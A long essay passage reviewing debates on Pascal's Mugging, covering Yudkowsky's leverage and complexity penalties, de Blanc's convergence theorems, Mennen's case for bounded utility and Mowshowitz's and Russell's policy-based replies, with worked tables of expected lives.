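### Why the penalty is not an argument for modesty

People with grand ambitions often hear a simpler argument. Most people who think the world's future depends on them are deluded, and you can't tell yourself apart from them, so you are probably deluded too. This resembles the coherence requirement, but Yudkowsky thinks it is a bad way to reason, chiefly because it leaves you no way to conclude that you aren't deluded. Once you have put yourself in a class of deluded people, you can dismiss any evidence that you don't belong there, and any doubts about the argument, as more of the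 delusion.

Someone who reasons like this can be a Pascal's Muggle even when the numbers are far smaller than a googolplex. If one person in a million is as important as you seem to be, 20 bits of evidence would bring the claim that you are that important to even odds. The modest person accepts the one-in-a-million figure without question, then finds a clever reason to discount each of the 20 bits. By the same standard, you should think you are deluded about living on Earth, because early Earthlings are much rarer among 10^80 centuries of life than important people are among Earthlings. Yudkowsky also refuses to believe that the only good people who can save the world are those who can't distinguish themselves from crackpots.

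When Yudkowsky wrote that a claim to influence 10^50 lives needs "just" 166 bits of evidence, a reader objected that 166 independent bits is a lot to ask of a novel argument. Yudkowsky admitted that "just" was a strange word. He also granted that if you doubt the evidence, a prior of 10^−50 becomes impossible to overcome, because insane people have hallucinated less likely things in far fewer than 10^50 tries. But he thought that anyone that wary of extreme numbers should also doubt the prior, and that it was never useful to adjust one while taking the other at face value.

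This is a fair warning against selective doubt, though the two sides are not equally doubtful. We can observe how often people are deluded, and that limits how much you can learn from your own impressions. But delusions of importance are nowhere near common enough to make the odds 10^50 to one against you, so they don't justify permanent modesty. If a thousand people wrongly believe they have made a great discovery for each one who has, you need about ten bits of evidence to reach even odds, and a few strangers who successfully repeat the experiment can supply that.

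Yudkowsky did not want to defend long shots in general. In an earlier essay, *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he wrote that anyone who plans their life around a one in 10,000 chance of a huge benefit is almost certainly doomed in practice, unless they have underestimated the chance. His example is Leo Szilard, the first physicist to see that a fission chain reaction, and hence a nuclear weapon, might be possible. Szilard had to persuade the physicist Enrico Fermi to take the idea seriously, and the chance that Szilard was right turned out not to be small.

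## 2013: Paying in proportion to the evidence, and adding a complexity penalty

The agent who refuses to pay after the stranger tears open the sky ignores the evidence in both his beliefs and his actions. Yudkowsky noticed that an agent with a leverage penalty can still act on the evidence. In another dialogue in *Pascal's Muggle*, the stranger offers to save 3↑↑↑3 lives and tears open the sky as before. The man says he is still not convinced, because the probability that the stranger is telling the truth is unimaginably small, but he hands over the five dollars anyway.

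When he woke up that morning, he would have given less than one chance in a billion to seeing such a thing. If a real Matrix lord could be expected to do it, the likelihood ratio is at least a billion to one. That raises the probability that the offer is genuine from 1/N to 10^9/N, and the expected number of lives saved is

N × 10^9/N = 10^9.

N cancels out as before, leaving the strength of the evidence. If the stranger had offered to save 3↑↑↑4 people, the expected benefit would still be a billion lives.

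The table shows how the stake grows with the evidence. The last two columns use the earlier example, where worlds like the mugger's had a probability of one in a million and c was 100, giving a prior of 0.0001/N. A life is again worth $5,000.

| Likelihood ratio | Expected lives, prior of 1/N | Expected lives, prior of 0.0001/N | Worth paying up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no evidence) | 1 | 0.0001 | $0.50 |
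| 10 | 10 | 0.001 | $5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | $500 |
| 10^9 | 10^9 | 100,000 | $500 million |

A hole in the sky makes this agent a billion times more willing to pay, so he can't fairly be accused of ignoring it. Likewise, the physicist whose colleague has explained dark energy could work hard to protect the googolplex people her equations imply, and the better her data, the harder he would work, but he would still insist that her equations were false.

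Yudkowsky found the reasoning "a bit suspicious" and overly clever, though less stupid than refusing to react at all. It made him nervous that someone would pay while claiming a probability of about 10^9/3↑↑↑3 of doing any good. He was right to be, because at $5,000 per life, saving an expected billion lives is worth $5 trillion. The person paying should therefore also give up his house if the stranger asks for it, despite being practically certain that this will do no good.

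The torn sky is also better evidence of the stranger's power than of his honesty. One commenter, writing as a friend and fellow Matrix lord, pointed out that nothing binds the stranger to his offer, since no third party controls the button, nobody more powerful will punish him for cheating, and he has no future deals to lose. If paying raises the chance that he presses the button by only one in a million, the billion expected lives become a thousand, which is still well worth five dollars.

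Others saw more ordinary reasons to pay. One commenter suggested that the stranger might be exaggerating and able to save only a billion people, which the leverage penalty makes far more believable than 3↑↑↑3. In *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* (2017), Zvi Mowshowitz would also refuse at first and pay once the sky opens. He argues that paying for bare claims encourages more people to make them, but nobody would tear open the sky to cheat him out of five dollars. He calls the leverage penalty "a crude hack" and thinks a good policy for dealing with strangers makes it unnecessary. A commenter answered that without the penalty, a tiny chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 lives outweighs any number of swindles. Mowshowitz replied that people in other worlds, including Matrix lords, reason as he does, so his policy has vast effects too. This may be true,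 but he gives no calculation showing that those effects favour refusing.

### Deciding that the prior was wrong

Yudkowsky thinks he would react differently. Before the sky opens, he would refuse to pay and accept that this commits him to a probability of about 1/3↑↑↑3. When it opens, he would say "You turned into a cat", a private joke about seeing something his whole picture of the world had ruled out. He would then pay and ask the stranger to explain where he went wrong. He would conclude that he should never have assigned such a low probability, rather than multiply 1/3↑↑↑3 by a likelihood ratio.

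His reason is that a person with good priors should almost never be in this position. Suppose you give a claim a prior of 10^−100 and then see evidence that favours it by 10^10 to one. Bayes' theorem puts the new probability at about 10^−90. But if the claim is false, the chance of seeing evidence that favours it so strongly is at most one in 10^10. Someone who tested one such claim a day would expect to wait about 27 million years. When it happens to you, you are much more likely to have misjudged the evidence or the prior.

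A reader objected that the dice in a game of Risk produce sequences this improbable all the time. Yudkowsky answered that nobody specifies the sequence before the game, and edited the essay to say that the rule applies to facts distinctive enough to write down in advance.

The mugger in the dialogue asks Yudkowsky to admit that he would take the offer seriously if he saw the sky torn open. Yudkowsky generously estimates that a lifetime of evidence can have a likelihood ratio of at most 10^(10^26). If that much evidence would be enough to convince him, his probability *now* must be at least about 10^−(10^26), and multiplying this by 3↑↑↑3 still gives practically 3↑↑↑3 lives. The mugger concludes that Yudkowsky should pay at once, without waiting to see the sky torn.

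Yudkowsky admits that his probabilities are incoherent, but says this is acceptable for a reasoner with limited computing power. He compares it to reasoning about a theorem. Suppose you accept some axioms but have no idea whether they imply a statement X, so you give X 50 percent. Then someone shows you a lemma Y, which probably follows from the axioms and from which X obviously follows. You now give "X and Y" 90 percent, more than you gave X alone, although two statements together can't be more probable than either one. If asked about X again, you will say 91 percent, because you have learned something about what your axioms imply that a perfect reasoner would have known from the start. Yudkowsky thinks that if he saw the torn sky, he would likewise learn that he had reasoned badly about his prior. The mugger therefore has to show him the evidence, because he learns nothing by imagining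 it.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a lemma shows why the theorem is true, and somebody who imagines the lemma in full detail has already learned it. The torn sky suggests that there is a mistake somewhere, but it doesn't show one in the argument about sole control or in the claim that you might have been any of the people who exist. People do respond sensibly to such hints, as when engineers recheck their calculations after a bridge collapses. But the engineers would have admitted beforehand that there was some chance of an error. Yudkowsky can't admit this about the leverage penalty, because even a tiny chance of an error would leave him open to the mugger again.

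Yudkowsky does have an argument for not admitting it. The mugger asks him whether he could make 3↑↑↑3 statements and be wrong only about once, and he agrees that he couldn't. But he can't respond by raising the probability of every far-fetched claim, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims can't add up to more than 1. If each had a probability of at least one in a trillion, there could be at most a trillion of them. This shows that nearly all such claims must have tiny probabilities, but not that the mugger's claim must. Yudkowsky says there must be some condition for taking a claim seriously enough to worry about overconfidence, but he doesn't say what it is.

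Mowshowitz accepts the same kind of inconsistency, but at an earlier point. He thinks the claim's probability rises out of the 1/3↑↑↑↑3 range as soon as someone makes it. He still doesn't pay until the sky opens, because he chose his policy before he heard the claim.

An agent that plans to revise its prior like this will also predictably disagree with its future self. Your probability today should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have tomorrow. Suppose you give the torn sky one chance in a trillion, and know that if you saw it you would think the offer 1 percent likely to be genuine. Your probability today that the offer is genuine should then be at least 10^−14, which is high enough to justify paying the mugger. If you insist on 1/3↑↑↑3, you won't put five dollars in your pocket before you go out, although you know that if you saw the torn sky you would desperately wish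 you had.

One commenter asked why an AI that reasoned this way would not rewrite itself in advance. Before the sky opens, the AI thinks that any torn sky it ever sees will almost certainly be a hallucination or a trick, so it should remove its disposition to be persuaded by one. Yudkowsky wrote in the essay that this part of his proposal was formally "a tad underspecified", and when another reader questioned the "tad", he agreed that it was very underspecified. He added that almost everything about reasoning under limited computing power was too, and that he wasn't sure an AI needed this feature.

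Revising the prior seems like good advice for people, since anyone who sees the sky open should doubt much of what they believed that morning. But as a defence of the penalty, it is an ad hoc exception. It lets strong evidence count once it arrives, but gives no weight beforehand to the possibility of such evidence. Yudkowsky's only rule for when to make the exception is that the evidence has arrived.

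### One expected life for a penny

The leverage penalty has another defect, which doesn't depend on any evidence. In the dialogue where a man gives the mugger's offer a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3, so that five dollars buys one expected life, he then asks whether the mugger would save 3↑↑↑3/500 lives for a penny. The mugger agrees. The man gives this smaller offer a probability of 500/3↑↑↑3, so a penny also buys one expected life, and he pays it.

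This man values every offer at one expected life, however little it costs and however many people it concerns. Branwen also finds this strange in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, remarking that an agent with a proportional penalty expects the same constant from every possible deal.

The total is worse. You can consider a story in which your action saves one person, another in which it saves two, and so on without end. If each has a probability of 1/N, the expected number of lives saved is

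1 × 1/1 + 2 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/3 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. The probabilities don't even make sense together if the stories exclude one another, since the first two already add up to 1.5.

One commenter hoped that this last point would solve the problem by itself. If probabilities have to add up to 1, the probability that exactly N people exist can't stay above 1/N for all large N, so perhaps vast populations are improbable enough without any special penalty. Another commenter replied that a few numbers can be exceptions, and the mugger can choose one. The complexity penalty makes 3↑↑↑3 enormously more probable than nearly all other numbers of about that size, because it is so easy to describe.

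Yudkowsky therefore combines the two penalties. Let K(N) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs N. A story about N people takes at least about that many bits to describe, so its prior under both penalties is at most about 2^−K(N)/N. Its expected benefit is

N × 2^−K(N)/N = 2^−K(N).

The table uses the rough lengths in Python from the earlier table, and ignores everything in the story except the number.

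| Lives at stake | Expected lives, complexity penalty only | Expected lives, leverage penalty only | Expected lives, both penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^18 | 3,600 | 1 | 4 × 10^−15 |
| 10^100 (a googol) | 1.4 × 10^83 | 1 | 1.4 × 10^−17 |
| 3↑↑4 | Practically 3↑↑4 | 1 | 8 × 10^−25 |
| 10^(10^100) (a googolplex) | Practically a googolplex | 1 | 3 × 10^−27 |

Yudkowsky says only that the whole thing "should converge", but the proof is short. The programs must be written so that no program is the beginning of another, which lets the computer tell where each one ends. If we toss a coin repeatedly and record the results as bits, the chance that they begin with a particular program of length L is 2^−L. They can't begin with two different programs, because one would then be the beginning of the other. The chances for all the programs therefore add up to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality,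 and it means the sum of 2^−K(N) over every N is also at most 1. All the stories together put at most one expected life at stake, or c lives if the limit on responsibility is c/N, so threats and promises can be added in any order without changing the result.

The man's penny is no longer well spent. At $5,000 a life, a penny buys two millionths of a life elsewhere, so he should refuse the deal if the story takes more than about 19 bits to describe. The case for paying under the torn sky is weaker too. Evidence of a billion to one is worth 30 bits, and the price of only five dollars adds another ten, so he should pay only if the combined complexity penalty for all stories of this kind is below about 40 bits. The penalty for a Matrix lord with his own universe could easily exceed that. The dialogue arrives at a billion expected lives because it leaves this penalty out.

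### What the proof assumes

The sum stays small only if there is a limit on how much one person can gain or lose. One commenter proposed a mugger who offers a single moment of pleasure 3↑↑↑3 times as intense as an ordinary good one. Yudkowsky replied that a brain would need about 3↑↑↑3 atoms to have such an experience, so a penalty that counts causal nodes would still apply. This claim about how minds work is plausible for minds like ours, but the prior doesn't guarantee it.

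There also has to be a limit on how many people can decide the same person's fate. A commenter imagined a Matrix lord who runs a vast number of simulated civilisations one after another. In each, he asks a few people for five dollars to keep a dust speck out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex simulations. Perhaps one person in a billion gets such an offer, so this much influence isn't rare. The limit on what each person can lose helps here, because if nearly everyone refuses, as the commenter expected, people in the later simulations face so many specks that one fewer makes almost no difference.

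A chain in which every link matters is harder to deal with. Suppose that a civilisation will last for N generations unless somebody ends it, and that one person in ten billion, spread evenly through its history, is in a position to do so. Half of these people have power over at least half of the civilisation, so your chance of having that much power is one in 20 billion, whatever N is. The limit of c/N fails because c, the number of deciders on whom each fate depends, grows with N in this world. With only the complexity penalty left, the sum diverges again. The essay assumes that each fate has about ten deciders, and it doesn't include any reply Yudkowsky may have made to the dust-speck example.

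The total stake still converges after you update on evidence. If your experiences had a prior probability of P, updating on them can multiply the total stake by at most 1/P. For a sight with a one-in-a-billion chance, the maximum factor is a billion, the same as in the man's calculation. The bound is very loose for a whole lifetime of experience, but it is always finite.

### De Blanc's theorems

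The complexity penalty is not the only prior with this problem. The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that a very large class of priors shares it. His agent faces something like a machine with infinitely many numbered buttons, each of which produces a numbered result. The agent has tried some of the buttons and gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits what it has seen. The theorem needs two conditions:

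- A computation can take the program for any such rule and return a positive number no larger than the rule's probability. This number is a computable floor.
- The agent's utilities have no limit, and their size is always at least that of some computable function that also has no limit.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of pressing any untried button is undefined, because infinitely many terms in the sum have a size of at least 1. For a computable utility function, expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded.

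The proof relies on how large a number a short program can produce. If all programs are listed in order, B(x) is the largest number that any of the first x produces. B is related to the "busy beaver" function, and it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that produces a number, de Blanc constructs a rule that agrees with everything the agent has seen and gives a result on the new button worth at least that number. The lower bound on the rule's probability may fall quickly, but it falls at a computable rate. B therefore exceeds the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often, and each time the probability multiplied by the utility is at least 1.

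A steeper penalty on length therefore doesn't help. If you divided a hypothesis's probability by 2^(2^L) instead of 2^L, where L is its length, the sum would still diverge, because the new penalty is computable too.

Two years later, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. The agent now chooses between policies, which are complete rules for how to act after any history. If utility is unbounded above in a way that a computation can exploit, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in this way, every policy's expected utility is undefined. This remains true after any finite amount of experience.

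The utility function in this version depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most questionable assumption, and compares it to caring about your perception of your family instead of about your family. The mugger's victims are people the agent will never see, so the second theorem doesn't apply directly to someone who cares about them. De Blanc also suggests avoiding the result with an uncomputable utility function, a smaller set of hypotheses or, most simply, bounded utility.

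The combined prior escapes because it lacks the computable floor that the first condition requires. It gives a program that creates N people a probability of at most about c × 2^−L/N, so a computable floor under that probability would give a computable ceiling on N. No computation can provide such a ceiling for every program, because the largest populations grow as B does. Running a program does not always give a count of its people, because some programs never finish and there is no general way to tell which.

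A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* noticed that the speed prior, which penalises running time, avoids the problem in the same way. Yudkowsky had rejected a penalty on computation in 2007 because it makes a painted backdrop more probable than real galaxies. Both penalties work because they depend on what a program does when it runs, not only on its length.

The leverage penalty removes the floor only if it counts whatever the agent values. If the agent cares about its own pleasure, a program can give it 3↑↑↑3 happy days without creating anyone else. A penalty that counts people then leaves the floor in place, so a defender of the penalty has to count moments or causal nodes instead.

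When an agent has infinitely many policies to choose from, there may be no best one, even if each has a finite expected utility. This problem doesn't arise in the alley, where there are only two options. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions using a Solomonoff-style prior, and gives it more general utility functions. An optimal policy is guaranteed to exist only if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that what happens very late can't make a large difference. In one example where the utility function isn't continuous, the agent should take a certain action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step.

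### Dividing up reality

In the dialogue, Yudkowsky argues that he must give the mugger's offer a probability of about 1/3↑↑↑3 or less because his expected utilities can't converge otherwise. That is a strange reason to believe something. A commenter objected that probabilities are meant to describe the world, so we shouldn't change them to make our utility calculations converge, and that if something has to change, it should be the utilities or the way we make decisions. This objection resembles Yudkowsky's own complaint about penalising computation.

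Yudkowsky tries to meet this standard by asking what reality would have to be like for the combined prior to give the true frequencies. He starts from the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematically possible world exists. Each world has a share of reality, which he calls "magical reality fluid", and the share is halved for every bit in the world's shortest program. The world divides its share equally among its causal nodes, so in a world with 3↑↑↑3 nodes, each node gets 1/3↑↑↑3 of the world's share. Unlike Wei Dai's measure, which gives more weight to people who are easier to locate, this scheme gives a lever-holder's node no more than a victim's.

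Yudkowsky chose a ridiculous name so that he wouldn't mistake his confusion for a solution. He finds some encouragement in quantum mechanics, because the branches in the many-worlds interpretation share a fixed total, and each branch's share matches the probability of its outcome. Perhaps the rest of reality works this way too. This works only if every world has finitely many nodes, or if some rule divides a finite share among infinitely many.

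A commenter made the idea more concrete by imagining a single computer that runs every possible program. A program of length L gets a fraction 2^−L of the computer's time and starts again whenever it finishes. If one run takes t steps, each step gets 2^−L/t of the total. The probability that you are a particular observer then depends on how much time the computer spends on that observer.

The commenter pointed out that this version has some odd consequences. An observer whose thoughts take more steps to compute counts for more. The version also favors worlds packed with observers over worlds like ours, where nearly all of the computation goes into empty space and stars, so you should suspect that you are in a dense simulation. On the other hand, a world gains nothing just by being larger, so the Presumptuous Philosopher's argument fails.

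Another reader thought that an untestable multiverse was useless as a guide to building an AI. Yudkowsky answered that he wasn't asserting that it exists. He wanted to show that the leverage and complexity penalties, which seem unrelated, don't contradict each other, and a single possible reality is enough to show that. He agreed that the picture still felt unnatural. It does show that the two penalties are consistent, but many incompatible priors could pass the same test, so this gives little reason to adopt his.

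Yudkowsky offered the combined prior as his best current idea, weak even by his own standards, and worried that it might imply something crazy about anthropic problems. He first called the matter a "semi-open" problem in the design of a friendly AI, one whose goals are good for people. A commenter replied that even if nobody found a flaw, building the prior into an AI would require much stronger arguments. Some researchers also doubted that reality comes in shares at all, and thought we simply care about some parts of it more than others. Yudkowsky changed "semi-open" to "wide-open". Hanson agreed with him that the leverage penalty seemed to deal with the basic problem, but expected people to soon propose new scenarios to upset it.

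## 2017 to 2018: Copies of you, and the case for bounded utility instead

In a December 2017 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Alex Mennen described a version of the mugging in which dividing by N doesn't protect you. Hanson had expected such a scenario. Mennen also argued that the problem comes from a common but mistaken assumption about value, so there was never any need to adjust probabilities with a penalty.

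Mennen calls this assumption the linear utility hypothesis. It holds that a life adds the same value to the world whatever else the world contains. If a planet of people and animals is worth one unit more than nothing, n copies of it are worth n units.

Yudkowsky relies on this assumption in *Pascal's Muggle* when he concludes that, because he would not pay to save 3↑↑↑3 lives, he must give the offer a probability of about 1/3↑↑↑3. That follows only if 3↑↑↑3 lives matter about 3↑↑↑3 times as much as one. Suppose instead that nothing can matter more than a trillion times as much as one life. If five dollars would otherwise save a thousandth of a life, refusing to pay shows only that you give the offer less than one chance in 10^15. Mennen therefore thinks the leverage penalty exists to protect the linear hypothesis from a counterexample.

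This is a fair account of Yudkowsky's argument from convergence, but it leaves out the fact that only a few of any N people can have sole power over the rest, whether or not anyone cares about them.

### Testing the belief with a small bet

Mennen also doubts that anyone believes what the penalty implies. Suppose the stranger has torn open the sky and then adds that an unlikely proposition X is true if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives. Later a third party offers you a bet on X for ordinary money. Most people would think they had learned something about X and might take the bet at good enough odds, but someone who still gave the stranger's claim a probability near 1/3↑↑↑3 should think they had learned nothing about X.

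The test is ingenious because it removes the vast stakes to isolate the belief. It doesn't isolate the belief perfectly, though, because you might think the stranger is a Matrix lord who exaggerates how many people he can save, and such a being could still know about X.

A probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 is hard to interpret if it does not show up in small bets. It could describe the odds you would accept in some currency whose value to you keeps growing in proportion to the amount you have, over that whole range. But Mennen disputes that anything has that kind of value.

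Yudkowsky justified giving some claims such tiny probabilities by arguing that the probabilities of rival claims can't add up to more than 1. Mennen replies that nobody can consider anything like 10^(10^26) rival hypotheses, so this rule never requires a probability below 10^−(10^26), and suggests roughly that figure as the minimum probability for any claim about the world. Anyone who accepts such a minimum and has linear values would have to pay the mugger, so the minimum is useful only to someone who also limits how much outcomes can matter.

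### One policy for every copy of you

In the new scenario, the world contains 3↑↑↑3 copies of you. A Matrix lord disguised as an ordinary man approaches one copy, describes his powers without offering evidence, and kills all the others if that copy won't pay five dollars. None of the others ever meets or imagines such a man.

The leverage penalty still makes it very improbable that you are the copy he approaches. Mennen thinks this is irrelevant, because you should choose one policy for every copy, as in Armstrong's theory. If this world is real, a policy of paying saves about 3↑↑↑3 lives. The world's prior probability depends on the length of its description, and nothing reduces it by a factor of 3↑↑↑3.

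Readers objected that Mennen had left out a more likely world, which has just as many copies of you but no Matrix lords, only the usual frauds. Let N be the number of copies, p the prior of the world with the Matrix lord, s the prior of the world with only frauds, and r the share of copies who meet a fraud. A policy of paying saves pN lives in expectation. It also hands five dollars to a fraud sN × r times, which costs srN/1000 lives. You should therefore pay only if

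p/s > r/1000.

N cancels again. With Mennen's figure of one in ten billion for r, you should refuse unless the world with the Matrix lord is at least 10^−13 times as probable as the other. That ratio corresponds to about 43 extra bits of description, and a Matrix lord with his own universe surely takes more than that.

One reader noticed that the answer could change if the man tears open the sky, because far fewer frauds can do that. If only one copy in 10^30 sees a faked tear in the sky, the threshold falls to 10^−33, or about 110 bits. So the policy calculation, like the leverage penalty, responds in proportion to the evidence, but it requires no claim about who you might have been.

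### Larger worlds without end

Mennen accepted the objection and answered it in a second post in February 2018, which argues that if the readers can add a world, anyone else can too. One such world has N^2 copies of you, and N Matrix lords each approach one copy and threaten N others. The readers can reply with a world of N^2 copies where every supposed Matrix lord is a fraud, Mennen can reply with a world of N^3 copies, and so on. The table ignores the priors of these worlds, which fall by only a few bits from one size to the next.

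| World | Effect of a policy of paying |
| --- | --- |
| N copies, one Matrix lord | Saves about N lives |
| N copies, only frauds | Costs about 10^−13 × N lives |
| N^2 copies, N Matrix lords | Saves about N^2 lives |
| N^2 copies, only frauds | Costs about 10^−13 × N^2 lives |
| N^3 copies, N^2 Matrix lords | Saves about N^3 lives |

You should pay if you stop after a row with Matrix lords, but refuse if you stop after a row with only frauds, since those worlds are so much more probable. Mennen compares this to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … adds up to 0 or 1. Here the terms also grow, so the total swings further each time.

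The readers are right if there is a largest possible population, because worlds of that size then outweigh all the smaller ones, and in those worlds the frauds outweigh the real Matrix lords. They are also right if the expected number of people is finite and Matrix lords are rare enough in worlds of every size. An average utilitarian can agree with them too, because under average utilitarianism no world can contribute more than its prior probability.

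Mennen is right if value is linear and only the complexity penalty limits how large a world can be, because a short program can specify N^2 or N^3 copies as easily as N. A defender would have to make the *worlds* less probable in proportion to their size to restore a definite answer, and the head count is no reason to do that.

Some readers of the first post concluded that perhaps they really should pay. In the sequel, Mennen argued that even this doesn't follow from the linear hypothesis. The first post had compared only a few salient possibilities, which Mennen now called a mistake because the conclusion depends on which ones you happen to include.

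The sequel allows one exception. Reality might have a finite total weight, as in Yudkowsky's "magical reality fluid", and value might be linear in weight instead of in the number of lives. If you think your own weight is about 10^−100 of the total, the mugger can't threaten people whose combined weight is more than 10^100 times yours unless your share is smaller than you thought. You can refuse him if you think the chance of that is less than 1 in 10^100. Mennen sees no strong reason to believe such a weight exists, and thinks it wrong to care less about some people because of a weighting that corresponds to nothing real.

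### A certain 10^100 lives or a gamble on 10^102

Mennen's case for bounded utility begins with a choice between two options, with no mugger involved. In the first, humanity grows into a civilisation of 10^100 people with long and happy lives. The second is a gamble with a 10 percent chance of 10^102 such people and a 90 percent chance that humanity goes extinct immediately. The gamble has an expected value of 10^101 lives, so it is ten times better under the linear hypothesis. Mennen expects almost everyone to choose the first option and to think the second reckless.

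The usual replies to the mugger don't work here, because nobody is lying and a one-in-ten chance is too high for anyone to round down to zero.

A reader objected that extinction might be bad rather than merely worth nothing. If extinction is worth −X lives, the gamble is worth 10^101 − 0.9X, and the safe option is better whenever X exceeds 10^101. Mennen answered that any fixed X becomes negligible once the populations are large enough. The reader then said that no number of lives would justify a 90 percent risk of extinction. Mennen called this a reasonable judgement, but one inconsistent with the linear hypothesis.

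Another reader tentatively preferred the gamble. This reader suspected that most people see 100 and 102 in the exponents and feel the outcomes are nearly the same size, when one is a hundred times larger. Mennen agreed that people are often insensitive to large numbers and should correct for it, but still couldn't accept a nine in ten chance of destroying everything after humanity had done so well. Both positions rest on intuition, and the reader's suspicion is plausible because nobody can picture either number.

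Even if Mennen is right about the choice, it shows only that value grows more slowly than the population, not that value has a limit. Suppose you valued a civilisation by the number of zeros in its population. You would choose the safe option, worth 100, over the gamble, worth 10.2. But you would accept the same 10 percent chance if the prize were more than 10^1000 people. Only someone who refuses the gamble for *every* prize has bounded utility.

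Mennen uses the mugging to move from the claim that utility grows more slowly to the claim that it has a limit. If your utility is unbounded, then for any probability, however small, some prize is large enough that you would pay five dollars for that chance of getting it. People refuse the mugger at any stakes, so Mennen concludes that their utility is bounded. This follows if the probability stays the same while the prize grows, but a defender of the leverage penalty says that the probability falls. Yudkowsky's unease about paying for a 10^9/3↑↑↑3 chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 lives is better evidence. That calculation already includes the penalty, and a person with linear values would have no reason to feel uneasy about such a bargain.

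### Whether each life counts for its own sake

Mennen had never seen anyone defend the linear hypothesis in full. The closest was an argument that you should pay ten times as much to save 20,000 birds as to save 2,000, because both numbers are tiny compared with the total number of birds, and any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Mennen was sympathetic to this argument, but it doesn't show that the whole curve is straight, and the mugger's threats span the whole curve.

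Commenters then offered a more direct defence, arguing that if the value of your experiences depends on what is happening in distant galaxies, nobody seems to value them for their own sake. A pig on a factory farm wants its suffering to stop, whether or not a million others feel the same. One of them thought it condescending to tell a person that her happiness matters less because someone else has already been happy in a similar way.

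The same commenter felt differently about exact copies. If someone uploads a mind to a computer and gives it a perfect experience, filling the universe with computers that repeat the experience seems to add little or nothing. Mennen used a similar case in which Alice and Bob are in danger, you can save only one of them, and you then learn that a copy of Alice is safely on its way to another planet. Mennen takes this as a reason to save Bob, who has no copy.

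The case is persuasive, but it helps less against the mugger than it seems to. Suppose that repeated lives add nothing and that specifying a life takes 10^15 bits. There are then at most 2^(10^15) different lives, or about 10^(3 × 10^14), which is far below 3↑↑↑3. But a Matrix lord whose story takes a few thousand bits can still threaten enough different people to make you pay. Ignoring repeated lives also doesn't help with the pig's neighbours, who are not copies of it. To refuse the mugger on these grounds, you need a much lower limit that also applies to people who are nothing like each other.

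### Mowshowitz's policy for strangers

Mowshowitz's policy of refusing bare claims, which he published two days after Mennen's first post, requires neither a leverage penalty nor a bound on utility. He admits that a bound would also solve the problem, but unlike Mennen he doesn't think utility should be very bounded. He argues that when people who each want fairly ordinary things build nations and civilisations together, the group cares about far more than any member does. Adding up people's values raises the bound, but the total stays bounded unless the number of people is unlimited.

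He illustrates the policy by comparing guns with bananas. Muggers carry guns because people hand over their wallets to someone with a gun. If people also paid muggers who pointed bananas, muggers would point bananas. He does pay once the sky opens, partly because he considers the sight worth more than five dollars.

He splits the leverage penalty into two rules. The first is not to reward people for saying larger numbers. If the only evidence for a number is that somebody said it, you should respond the same way to 3↑↑↑3 and 3↑↑↑↑3, but a number you can check, such as a count of birds, should affect you in full. The second is to apply Bayes' rule properly, which usually means heavily discounting anything that appears to give you enormous influence. He leaves open how large the discount should be.

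One reader doubted that a policy of paying would attract swindlers, because nobody goes around claiming to be a Matrix lord and a swindler would spend more than five dollars finding out who pays. If you worried about imitators, you could pay until the demands became too frequent or too expensive. But if you valued 3↑↑↑3 lives at 3↑↑↑3 times one life, you would keep paying every fraud and look desperately for more money when yours ran out.

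The calculation with copies shows when Mowshowitz's argument works. In a single small world, the loss from extra frauds is negligible beside the threat. In a world with N copies of you, the loss is srN/1000 lives, which grows with N. If a policy of paying raised the share of copies who meet a fraud from one in ten billion to one in a thousand, the threshold for p/s would rise from 10^−13 to 10^−6, and you should refuse a Matrix lord whose story needs just 20 extra bits. But this is the readers' reply to Mennen with a higher rate of fraud, so the ladder of ever larger worlds defeats it too.

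Planning ahead may also protect you from your own mistakes about tiny probabilities. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue, adding a gang of muggers who prey on people with unbounded utility. Pascal expects to meet one tomorrow, and his friend Arnauld urges him to decide now how he will respond. Half of the muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest and half have a 10^−20 chance, but Pascal can't tell which is which. Whatever probability he guesses, the mugger offers enough happy days to make the deal look 50 percent better than keeping his wallet, which is worth one happy day.

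On average, a mugger has about a 5 × 10^−17 chance of being honest. If Pascal guesses 10^−16, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10^16 days. Given the average chance, that offer is worth about three quarters of a day, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10^−20, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10^20 days, which are worth about 7,500, so he should plan to accept. He therefore plans to refuse muggers who seem unusually honest and pay those who seem unusually dishonest.

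Pascal objects that someone who knows his guesses are worthless should ignore them. Russell then supposes that Pascal has some skill at estimating, and that his errors are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. In one example, Pascal should treat an estimate of 10^−10 as about 5,000 times too high and an estimate of 10^−20 as about 1,500 times too low. The correction is always finite, so Pascal still hands over his wallet if the mugger promises enough.

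### What a limit on value costs

A limit does stop the mugger, but its effects on other choices depend on how high it is. Suppose that every B happy lives take the world half of the remaining way to the best possible value. The first B lives are worth 1/2, the next B are worth 1/4, and so on, and no number of lives is worth more than 1. The mugger can offer at most the whole remaining distance. If five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life, it is worth about 0.0007/B of that distance, so you should refuse to pay if his offer has a probability below 0.0007/B.

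| B | Refuse the mugger below | 10^100 lives or the gamble on 10^102 | Value of one more life when there are already 10^80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^11 | 7 × 10^−15 | Play safe | Practically none |
| 10^80 | 7 × 10^−84 | Play safe | Half of the first life's |
| 10^100 | 7 × 10^−104 | Play safe | Practically the same as the first life's |
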